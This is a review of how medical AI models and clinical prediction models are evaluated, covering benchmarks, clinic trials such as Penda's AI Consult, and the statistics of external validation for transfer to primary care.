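Developers usually compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. Suppose that a share w<sub>k</sub> of the questions belongs to category k, and that a model answers a share a<sub>k</sub> of those correctly. Its score is

$$S=\sum_k w_k\,a_k$$

The weights depend on who chose the questions, and they differ from the weights for a clinic's visits. The accuracies a<sub>k</sub> can also differ, because a written case usually contains the facts needed to solve it, while a clinic note may not.

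*Performance Gaps and Optimization Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) evaluated ten leading models on MedBench, a Chinese medical benchmark, between June and December 2024. The models scored 86% on medical knowledge and 72% on complex reasoning. They would therefore score about 83% on a test with 80% knowledge questions and 20% reasoning questions, but about 75% on a test with the proportions reversed, which may be closer to a clinic's work.

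An overall score can also hide a weakness in the first step of a consultation. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* describes a test of 21 models on 29 written cases. Overall scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, but the models were weak at listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms.

Some researchers have written benchmarks for primary care. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) bases its benchmark on Kenya's national guidelines for dispensaries and health centres. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compares five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases from a local collection. The mix of cases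 in such benchmarks is closer to a clinic's, but they still use written cases.

### Emergency records and patient actors

The best-known results of 2026 come from hospital cases. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real emergency patients at three stages, from triage to admission. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, the model diagnosed the patients better overall than two experienced physicians given the same information. The model received only text, whereas doctors in practice can also examine the patient.

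The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* describes two more systems. MIRA, developed in Germany and built on GPT-4o and o1-preview, was tested on emergency cases from the MIMIC-IV database, with a second program playing the patient. It diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for four specialists and 71.1% for a mixed team of residents and specialists. Google's AMIE, built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, managed 100 cases over several visits with actors who typed their answers. Its plan for the first visit was appropriate in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for 21 primary care physicians.

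These tests covered a narrow range of patients. MIMIC-IV also comes from Beth Israel, so both emergency studies used records from the same hospital. AMIE's cases followed British guidelines. MIMIC-IV is also available to researchers, so its cases may have been in the models' training data, which would make MIRA's score too high.

MIRA's average accuracy also depends heavily on the mix of cases. It was 98.6% accurate for appendicitis, but 72.4% for pneumonia and 77.6% for urinary tract infections. If 10% of a clinic's patients had appendicitis and the rest were divided equally between the two infections, its average accuracy would be 77%. The doctors also found the infections harder, so MIRA could still be more accurate than they were.

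The base models behind MIRA and AMIE, which are OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, all date from 2024. Newer models probably do better on the same cases. When Google's researchers moved AMIE to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its specialised design had almost no advantage over the plain model. But even a much stronger model depends on what someone has asked, measured and written down.

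### Thin histories, local languages and unavailable tests

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 members of the public on ten medical scenarios. People who used a language model did noticeably worse than the model did alone.

Community health workers' questions can also lack essential details. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 7,143 spoken questions from 101 of these workers in Rwanda. For a sample of 506 questions, physicians and other experts rated the answers of five models and local clinicians on 11 measures, using a scale of 1 to 5. Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o averaged about 4.5, and Gemini's answers scored 0.83 points higher than general practitioners' answers.

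However, nurses had already rejected 1,534 questions, or 21%, for reasons such as missing information and inaudible recordings. The health workers had also trained for a day to describe cases fully, and linguists had corrected the transcripts. A tool in daily use would receive the unfiltered questions. Rutunda and colleagues add that the evaluators seemed to favour the models' longer, more structured answers.

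When the questions were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower but still scored higher than the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron-70B, produced unusable answers.

A chatbot that can ask questions does not always ask enough of them. Si, Meng and colleagues, in *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases* (2025), tested this with simulated patients, who are healthy people trained to present a complaint and give scripted answers. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they consulted ERNIE Bot 3.5, a chatbot from Baidu, 384 times. Half of these trials presented unstable angina, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart, and half presented asthma. In February 2025 the researchers repeated the two cases with primary care providers in the Chinese city of Luohe and with two newer models:

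| | Luohe providers | ERNIE Bot 3.5 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 384 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of essential checklist completed | 37% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| Correct diagnosis | 25% | 77% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Correct medication | 10% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 35% | 92% | 92.5% | 100% |
| At least one inappropriate medication | 20% | 58% | 67.5% | 60% |

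For asthma, ERNIE Bot completed only 5% of the essential checklist. It still made the right diagnosis far more often than the providers did, partly because it could offer several diagnoses. *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*, a discussion-paper version of the study, reports an accuracy of 55.5% when only the chatbot's first diagnosis counts.

Every simulated patient had one of the two diseases, so the experiment measured sensitivity but not specificity. A chatbot that diagnosed angina in everyone with chest pain would do well on the angina cases, but at a clinic it would alarm many people whose pain came from a strained muscle.

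The extra tests and medicines are a larger problem where supplies are short. A patient whose clinic lacks a recommended test has to travel for it or go without. ERNIE Bot prescribed an average of 4.1 medicines per consultation, compared with 0.65 for the providers. It also prescribed more to patients who said they were wealthy (4.5) than to those who said they were poor (3.7), although their symptoms were the same.

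Models also need to be corrected for local disease patterns. Suppose a model's training text leads it to attribute 1% of fevers to malaria, while the true share at a clinic is 20%. The odds of malaria should then be about 25 times higher than the model's estimate. Developers can state the local prevalence in the model's instructions, along with the available tests and medicines, which is much easier than retraining. They still have to check whether the model uses this information correctly.

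Penda's instructions for AI Consult include a summary of Kenyan guidelines. Staff revised the instructions after feedback from clinicians so that the tool would not request tests the clinics lacked or histories they did not routinely take. A model that follows guidelines written for specialist hospitals would need similar changes.

China has also had two large randomised trials of chatbots. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot they had designed with local residents. *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them* reports that the chatbot improved health awareness and the quality of consultations among more than 2,100 participants. Neither result shows that patients became healthier, and the programme included lessons that prepared people to use the chatbot.

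In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot alone, use it with staff support, or not use it. The chatbot took a history and wrote a referral report for a specialist. The trial involved 111 specialists at two health centres, so it is better evidence about referred patients than about patients whom a village clinic treats without referral.

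### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

Every comparison above in which a model outperformed clinicians used records, written questions or simulated patients. The most thorough evidence from working clinics concerns AI Consult, a tool in which GPT-4o checks clinicians' notes as they type and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Its users are clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of medical training and an internship. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer credited the tool with helping her find an infant's heart murmur. She had to hear the murmur herself, since GPT-4o received only her notes.

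An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. In 3.4% the model invented something, most often by misreading an abbreviation or a medicine's name. It gave harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes.

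Penda's own earlier audit of 100 cases found no unsafe advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of that result was about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably judged harm differently.

Korom and colleagues studied the automatic version in early 2025, in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians access to the tool. Physicians who did not know which visits had used it rated a sample of the notes. The error rates below follow from the reported relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error:

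| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These figures exclude the first month, when the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. Clinicians were ignoring many red alerts. Penda then introduced coaching, showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved, and made the software faster.

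The ratings are less certain than the sample size suggests. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance about whether it contained an error. They based their ratings on the notes, so a clinician who wrote a fuller note could receive a better rating without treating the patient differently. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

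The later trial by Agweyu and colleagues was designed to measure patient outcomes. From April to July 2025, it enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, where 52 clinical officers used AI Consult and 51 worked without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to more advanced care, or harm such as a missed diagnosis.

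Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the clinics contributed unequally to the two groups; one supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the others. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

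The tool did improve the notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. But the trial found no clear difference in the use of antibiotics or malaria medicines, or in the care of patients with high blood pressure or malnutrition. The experts judged 918 of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers fully followed 195 of these alerts, partly followed 573 and did not follow 232.

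A newer model might achieve more. OpenAI reports that performance on its HealthBench test doubled from GPT-4o to o3, a later reasoning model. But Penda prioritized quick responses over stronger reasoning, because clinicians find it awkward to change a plan they have already explained to the patient.

Penda's clinics are private and urban, with laboratories, pharmacies, electronic records and regular audits. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more where care is worse, but it would also have less information in a clinic that keeps brief paper notes. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million investment in AI tools for 1,000 primary care clinics, starting in Rwanda, according to The Borgen Project.

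## What an external validation can and cannot establish

Few clinics could run a trial as large as Penda's. Most have to judge a model from an external validation, usually done with patients from another hospital. The validation measures how accurate the model was for that hospital's patients at the time, but a clinic wants to know how accurate the model will be for its own patients, on whom nobody has tested it.

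### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

Suppose researchers test one model at k hospitals. Write Y<sub>i</sub> for the AUROC they measure at hospital i, S<sub>i</sub> for its standard error, and μ<sub>i</sub> for the true AUROC there, which they would find with unlimited patients. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, describe the usual random-effects model, which treats the hospitals as draws from a larger population:

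$$Y_i\sim N(\mu_i,S_i^2),\qquad \mu_i\sim N(\mu,\tau^2)$$

Here μ is the mean and τ the standard deviation of the true AUROC across all such hospitals. Testing more patients reduces S<sub>i</sub> but does not change τ.

A confidence interval gives a range for the average μ. A prediction interval gives a range for the true AUROC at the next hospital, so it has to include τ:

$$\hat\mu\pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+SE(\hat\mu)^2}$$

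The multiplier t<sub>k−2</sub> comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger when there are few hospitals, because they give a poor estimate of τ.

If six hospitals have a mean AUROC of 0.85, with a between-hospital standard deviation of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.02 for the mean, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 0.85 ± 1.96 × 0.02, or about 0.81 to 0.89. The 95% prediction interval for a seventh hospital's AUROC is 0.85 ± 2.78 × √(0.05² + 0.02²). The square root is 0.054, so the margin is 0.15 and the interval runs from about 0.70 to 1.00.

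More patients at the same six hospitals would hardly narrow this range. Even with unlimited patients, the standard error of the mean would be 0.05/√6, which is still 0.02. More hospitals do help, up to a point. The table assumes very large test sets, and the same mean and standard deviation throughout:

| Hospitals tested | 95% confidence interval for the mean | 95% prediction interval for the next hospital |
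|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.79 to 0.91 | Wider than the whole AUROC scale |
| 6 | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| 24 | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.95 |

With one or two hospitals the formula gives no interval at all.

An upper limit of 1.00 is implausible. It arises because the formula assumes a symmetrical bell curve, while an AUROC of 0.85 can fall further than it can rise. Snell and colleagues found in simulations that the logit scale, ln(AUROC/(1 − AUROC)), usually fits better. On that scale, the example's range is about 0.64 to 0.95, so both limits of the symmetrical range were too high.

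Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that the 95% coverage is only an average over many repetitions of the whole meta-analysis. When there are few studies, most intervals cover nearly all future sites but some cover far fewer, and nobody can tell which kind they have. The formula above also falls short of 95% on average in this case.

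The model's predictions are also uncertain, because a different sample of training patients would have produced different ones. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, show how to divide the uncertainty of a validation result between the model and the limited number of test patients. The division depends on the performance measure, so someone who cares most about calibration might collect more test patients, while someone who cares most about clinical usefulness might build a more reliable model.

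### Good averages that hide variation

*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) examined QRISK2, which predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers built it from the records of British general practices. Across 364 other practices, the average AUROC was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833, but the prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88.

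Calibration can vary much more. Riley and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg, which researchers tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average it predicted 102 cases for every 100 that occurred, but the prediction interval for a new population ran from 38 to 272 predicted cases per 100.

*Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence* reports an average external AUROC of 0.84 for models that predict from MRI scans whether prostate cancer will return. The confidence interval is 0.79 to 0.90, and the prediction interval is 0.70 to 0.98. The studies tested different models, so the prediction interval combines differences between models with differences between hospitals. The prediction interval for internal tests was nearly as wide (0.74 to 0.99).

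All of these intervals are valid only if the next site resembles the ones already tested, and a primary clinic is not a random draw from a set of hospitals. If clinics differ from hospitals by some average amount δ, the interval for a clinic should be centred on μ + δ, but δ cannot be estimated from hospitals alone, however many are tested.

The Wells score for leg clots shows that δ can be large and in an unexpected direction. In the hospital outpatients used to develop the score, 3% of the low-risk group had a clot. Riley and colleagues report that 12% of the low-risk group did in primary care patients, so a doctor could not safely use a low score to rule out a clot. Clots were more common in the primary care group because its doctors had selected and defined suspected cases differently.

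### Mortality models in US hospitals

In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) measured how performance varies when models are moved between American intensive care units. Their data covered 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals in the eICU database. They used logistic regression to predict death in hospital from 14 inputs recorded in the first 24 hours, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.

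For the comparison between hospitals they used only the ten with the most stays. They trained a model on 1,631 stays from each hospital, tested it at the others, and repeated this with 100 random samples. They then pooled all the hospitals into four regions and did the same with 5,000 stays from each. The table gives the median result and, in brackets, the range of the middle half:

| Measure | Hospital to hospital | Region to region |
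|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.801 (0.778–0.832) | 0.804 (0.795–0.813) |
| Calibration slope | 0.853 (0.725–0.983) | 0.968 (0.904–1.018) |
| Gap in missed deaths between racial groups | 9.3 points (4.6–16.8) | 4.0 points (1.8–7.4) |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.853 and no other error, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 87%, and a predicted 2% to about 3.5%. The last row compares African American, Hispanic and Asian patients as one group with everyone else. It gives the difference in the share of deaths the model failed to flag.

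A model's AUROC at a new hospital was typically only 0.018 lower than its internal score, but the middle half of results ranged from a loss of 0.065 to a gain of 0.032. Models from the hospital with the most stays, which also had an unusually low death rate, typically lost 0.087.

Chance accounts for some of this spread. The internal score came from a tenth of each hospital's sample, or 163 patients. With a death rate of 6%, about ten of them died, which is too few for a stable AUROC.

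The racial gaps need similar caution. At the same death rate, 1,631 patients include about 98 deaths. If a quarter of those deaths were in the minority group and the model missed 30% of deaths in both groups, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 7 points. With 5,000 patients, the gap would be about 4 points, roughly what the researchers measured between regions. One hospital had only 74 minority patients, so its gap must depend on a few deaths. Singh and colleagues are right that AUROC and calibration do not reveal such gaps and that validators should check for them separately, but their data are weaker evidence of how large the gaps are.

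Pooling by region clearly improved calibration. The regional models were trained on more patients as well as more hospitals, so either could explain the improvement. A slope below 1 is a common sign of overfitting, and a model for a single hospital was trained on a sample with fewer than 100 deaths.

All the hospitals belonged to one provider's telehealth programme for intensive care. The differences between them are probably smaller than those between a hospital and a primary clinic.

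### Why a score falls at a new site

A lower score in an external test is not enough to determine why a model did worse. Possible causes include faults in the developer's work, which better practice would remove, and real differences between sites, which remain however careful the developer is.

An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training cases, so it does worse on new patients, even those from the same hospital. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, give the example of a model that predicts muscle injuries in elite footballers. It scored 0.64 on an AUROC-like scale for the players used to build it. Bootstrapping, which rebuilds the model on random resamples of the same players and measures how much each version overfits, lowered the estimate to 0.59. If the model had then scored 0.59 at another club, the drop from 0.64 could have been due to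 overfitting alone, without any distribution shift.

Leakage can come from how developers split their data, as well as from inputs such as the antibiotic orders in Epic's sepsis model. The developers of CheXNet, a chest X-ray network, first split their data by image instead of by patient, so X-rays of one person could be in both the training and test sets. After they corrected this, the network still did worse at other hospitals, so leakage was only part of the problem.

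A site may also use a model to answer a question the model was not trained to answer. In the 1990s researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would survive with normal hospital care. They hoped to use it to decide who could safely go home, and stated their assumption that low-risk patients would do about as well there. Patients with asthma survived unusually often because doctors quickly moved them to intensive care, so a clinic that followed the model might have sent them home. An external test at a second hospital would have confirmed the model's predictions of survival with hospital care if doctors there treated asthma patients just as promptly.

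A difference in case mix can lower a model's AUROC even when its predicted risks are exactly right. Suppose that half of the patients at one hospital have a 5% risk and half have a 60% risk. A model that predicts these risks exactly has an AUROC of 0.81. At a second hospital, half have a 5% risk and half have a 20% risk. The model again predicts the risks exactly, but its AUROC is 0.67 because the patients are more alike. Researchers can calculate this expected AUROC from the predicted risks alone. If they then measured an AUROC of 0.60 at the second hospital, case mix would explain 0.14 of the 0.21 drop, and the other 0.07 would need another explanation.

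Van Calster and colleagues report that 104 cardiovascular models had a median AUROC of 0.76 in the data used to build them and 0.64 in external tests. Adjusting for differences in patients' characteristics raised the external figure to 0.68. About a third of the drop therefore occurred because the test patients, who had taken part in clinical trials, were more alike than ordinary patients are.

Finally, the relation between inputs and outcome may differ because staff treat, measure or record things differently. When researchers also matched patients on hospital procedures, including the scanner and the priority of the X-ray order, the AUROC of the hip-fracture model described earlier fell further, from 0.67 to 0.52, barely better than chance. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model can even do worse at a new site because measurements there are better than those it was built on.

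Several checks help to separate these causes:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Test on new patients from the source site, or use bootstrapping | The score falls there too |
| Leakage | Repeat the internal test with each patient in one dataset only, and only with information available at the time of prediction | The internal score falls |
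| Case mix | Calculate the AUROC expected from the predicted risks | The expected AUROC is also lower |
| Changed relation | Refit the model on patients from the new site | The refitted model does clearly better than the original |

The last check needs many local patients with known outcomes, since a model refitted on too few will itself be overfitted.

Developers can also design a model so that the causes are easier to separate. One system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina has a first stage that marks the layers of tissue and a second that uses them to decide whether the patient needs a specialist. The error rate was 5.5% on the original type of scanner and 46% on another. After the developers retrained only the first stage, the error rate on the new scanner fell to about 3%. The new scanner had changed the image, but the relation between tissue and disease still held. This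 worked because experts could mark the tissue layers by hand. The approach is much harder to apply to hospital records, where nobody can directly label the state of health behind a list of prescriptions and blood tests.

### Weighting a test towards the clinic

A clinic can also assess in advance how far a published test applies to its own patients. One method is a membership model, the kind of classifier described earlier for estimating how much two sites differ. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* used one to compare the patients in the training data with those in the external test. If the membership model's AUROC is close to 0.5, the external test mostly checks what *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* calls the prediction model's reproducibility. It leaves largely untested what that paper calls transportability,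 meaning how well the prediction model works for patients who differ from those it was built on.

The same kind of model can supply weights. Let m(x) be the probability that a patient with inputs x comes from the clinic, in a dataset with equal numbers from the clinic and the external hospital. The estimated error at the clinic is then

$$\hat R_Q(f)=\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)\neq y_i]}{\sum_i w(x_i)},\qquad w(x)=\frac{m(x)}{1-m(x)}$$

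The sums cover the hospital's patients, so the clinic only has to supply inputs, not diagnoses. Sperrin and colleagues recommend this kind of weighting when nobody can test a model on its intended patients. If a hospital reports accuracy by subgroup, the clinic can weight the subgroups instead of individual patients.

In the earlier worked example, advanced disease made up 80% of the hospital's 300 cases and 20% of the clinic's. To match the clinic's mix, each advanced case in the hospital's test gets a weight of 0.25, and each early case a weight of 4. The estimated sensitivity falls from 88% to 67%, which is correct for the clinic. But the estimate now depends mainly on the hospital's 60 early cases and is only about as precise as an unweighted test of 92 cases. If the hospital had tested no early cases, weighting could not have corrected the estimate.

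Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose a more detailed comparison. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's data and then reconstructs it, on the developer's patients. The worse it reconstructs a new patient's data, the less that patient resembles those the clinical model was built on. The developer can share the autoencoder without sharing patient records.

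Researchers tested models that predict death within 30 days of a heart-valve procedure, using 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals. Each hospital in turn served as the external site. At four of them, the model did worse than in its internal test. When the researchers gave more weight to patients who resembled those used to develop the model, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of the four. At the fourth, fewer patients died than the inputs would suggest, so P(Y|X) itself may have differed, which weighting by inputs cannot correct.

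This weighting estimates how the model would perform at the hospitals that developed it, but a clinic needs to know how it would perform on the clinic's own patients. For a new site, Azizmalayeri and colleagues leave the patients unweighted and report separate results for those who resemble the development data and those who do not. Errors were larger for the unfamiliar patients at all five hospitals. The size of the difference is hard to interpret because the researchers mainly used the Brier score, which depends on patients' risk as well as the model's accuracy. Even when every predicted risk is correct, the expected score is 0.03 for patients with a 3% risk and 0.09 for patients with a 10% risk. The researchers also found a difference in AUROC, so the Brier score's dependence on risk does not fully explain the difference between the two groups.

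Similarity between sites is also an unreliable guide to a model's performance. Singh and colleagues measured how much the inputs differed between each pair of hospitals and found that these differences correlated only weakly with the loss of AUROC or calibration. Two sites can record similar patient data and still treat their patients differently.

### The dispute over local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that external validation has become the final test before a model is used, but is unfit for that role. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, regardless of the population the product is meant for. Companies then sell the product across many countries and types of hospital. Accuracy on external data also cannot show whether local staff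 will act on the predictions or whether patients will benefit.

One proposal is for each site to test a model on its own past records and then run it in silent mode, recording its predictions without showing them to staff. The site would adjust the model with the data it collected and repeat the test at intervals for as long as it used the model.

Their case is most convincing for models with what they call operational inputs, which describe how a hospital delivers care. They remark that if a readmission model worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how. Such inputs can be very informative. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes models for about 42.9 million hospitalisations that used only administrative data and records of staff activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models came close to the published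 results of models with full records. A model like that has learned a good deal about how hospitals work, which may not apply in a clinic because clinics work differently.

The argument for repeating an external validation is also strong. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland, it predicted an average risk of 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died, and 7.6% in 2011, when 2.8% died. Its AUROC showed no steady decline over those years.

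Van Calster and colleagues start from nearly the same premises. They hold that no model is simply "validated", because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. They also question journals' demands for an external validation in every paper on a new model, since researchers may then report only the setting where the result was good. But they conclude that medicine needs more and better external tests, at many sites, so that users know how much performance varies, and they recommend a local test before use. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) explain that results from elsewhere count because a model is more likely to be useful in an untested setting if it has done well in more populations and settings.

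External tests also help a clinic decide which model to try, because it cannot run every product silently for a year. In *All models are local* (2023), an earlier version of their article, Youssef and colleagues accept that external validation builds confidence in a model for a well-defined population, but suggest that it may be unnecessary for establishing the model's reliability. In support, they cite the study by Singh and colleagues, which they describe as a test at 179 facilities, although the hospital-to-hospital comparison covered ten. A typical AUROC loss of 0.018 would hardly justify ignoring results from other hospitals.

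Sperrin and colleagues took a third position a year before the article by Youssef and colleagues. They say a model can only be valid for a named population and setting, and that every test should aim at one. Their example is T-MACS, which was developed in Manchester and predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. A test in Australia and New Zealand offers little evidence for a hospital in London, but would be very valuable to one in Sydney. They add that a model may not need an external test if developers build it from a large sample of the patients it is meant for and correct for overfitting. Where a test population differs from the intended one, they say researchers should report the difference as a "validation gap".

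Youssef and colleagues object in *All models are local* that developers cannot always identify a target population in advance, and that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are. Even facilities with similar patients may have different equipment and workflows, so Youssef and colleagues would still want a pilot at each site. Their argument is a good reason not to skip local testing just because the patients look alike. It is weaker against Sperrin and colleagues' main demand, that researchers name the intended setting and test there whenever they can.

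The practical objection to local validation is that the sites that most need it are the least able to do it. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* (van Maurik, Doodeman et al., 2024) reports a shortage of good data even from secondary hospitals, where many models developed in tertiary care might be most useful. A village clinic may never learn the final diagnosis of a patient it sends home. Running a model in silent mode can make up for missing past records, but it cannot produce more cases of a rare disease.

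When a clinic has few cases, results from other sites remain useful. Suppose a clinic tests a model on 750 patients, 15 of whom have the disease, and measures an AUROC of 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.08. If the clinic is comparable to the six hospitals in the first example, whose mean was 0.85, the best estimate weights the two sources by their precision, which gives about 0.80. Fifteen cases are too few to tell whether the clinic is comparable, and if it is not, that estimate is too optimistic.

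Testing after a model goes live is also weakened because staff act on the predictions and so change the outcomes used to judge them, as with the sepsis alerts. *From bedside to bench* mentions this problem briefly. Testing in silent mode avoids it, but can only be done before the model goes live.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* sensibly suggests that a hospital building a model for itself can rely on internal and local tests followed by a silent trial. Tests at other institutions become important when the model will be used more widely.

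For primary care, the most practical approach may be to test a model in a random sample of the type of clinic that will use it. China could not validate every product in each of its 570,000 village clinics, but researchers could test a product in 30 of them. The prediction interval would then apply to other village clinics, as the QRISK2 interval does to British practices. Clinics that differ from the sample, or that have enough patients for a useful test, would still need their own validation.

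### Conclusions an external test supports

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that people may wrongly take the word "validated" as approval for clinical use. A well-run external test at one hospital supports narrower conclusions:

- The model had roughly the measured accuracy for that hospital's patients, with its equipment and labels, during the test period.
- If the result is good, the model does not depend entirely on chance patterns or cues that exist only at the source site.
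- If the result is poor, the model needs investigation before anyone uses it at a similar site.

Tests at several hospitals also give an estimate of how much performance varies between hospitals of that kind. Even then, these questions remain open for a primary clinic:

- How accurate the model is for patients whom no doctor has referred.
- Whether a threshold or predicted risk from the hospital means the same at the clinic.
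- Whether the model relies on a cue that hospitals share and clinics lack, such as a chest drain.
- How many of the clinic's images or records the model could process at all.
- Whether staff would act on its output, and whether patients would be healthier as a result.
- How long any of the results will remain true.

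## What third-party testing and approval add

Buyers tend to trust a model more if a third party has tested it or a regulator has approved it. Either step can make the published accuracy more reliable, but how relevant that accuracy is to a primary clinic depends on where the test patients came from.

### Independent testers and representative patients

Developers can make a model look better than it is by testing many versions on one test set, leaving out difficult images or publishing only their best results. An independent tester can prevent most of this by using sealed data, meaning cases that the developer has never received. But if the sealed data come from leading hospitals, the result still applies only to such hospitals. Write R̂<sub>dev</sub> for the error that the developer reports. The difference between this figure and the error at the clinic has two parts:

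$$R_Q(f)-\hat R_{\text{dev}}=\left[R_P(f)-\hat R_{\text{dev}}\right]+\left[R_Q(f)-R_P(f)\right]$$

Independent testing can remove the first part, but the second part, the effect of distribution shift, is the same whoever runs the test.

The model in the earlier worked example had a sensitivity of 88% at the hospital and 67% at the clinics. Suppose its developer had made 20 equally good versions, tested them all on the same 200 diseased hospital patients and published the best result. Each result would have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best result would typically be about 4 points too high, at 92%. Real versions share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller. An independent tester with new patients from the same hospital would measure about 88%, which would remove 4 of the 25 points between the published result and the clinics'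 result.

Conversely, a developer can test its system on the kind of patients that primary clinics see. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* describes the pivotal trial (the main study behind an application for approval) of IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to detect diabetic retinopathy autonomously. In 900 people at ten primary care sites, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. If the manufacturer reported the trial fairly, a primary clinic can learn more from it than from an independent test on a tertiary hospital's images.

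### Retinopathy systems in Chandigarh and Punjab

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent test of retinopathy software on patients from public clinics in northern India. The researchers invited five companies to take part. One declined, and another, whose product had FDA approval, left the study after an interim analysis found low specificity. The abstract describes this as the company's choice, while the main text describes it as an exclusion.

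Between March and June 2021, the researchers tested the other three systems on 250 people with diabetes, 182 from a primary health centre and 68 from a clinic at a large teaching hospital in Chandigarh. Optometrists seated patients in a dark room for at least two minutes to widen their pupils without eye drops, then photographed their eyes with a low-cost camera. They uploaded the photographs themselves, and the companies had no direct access to them.

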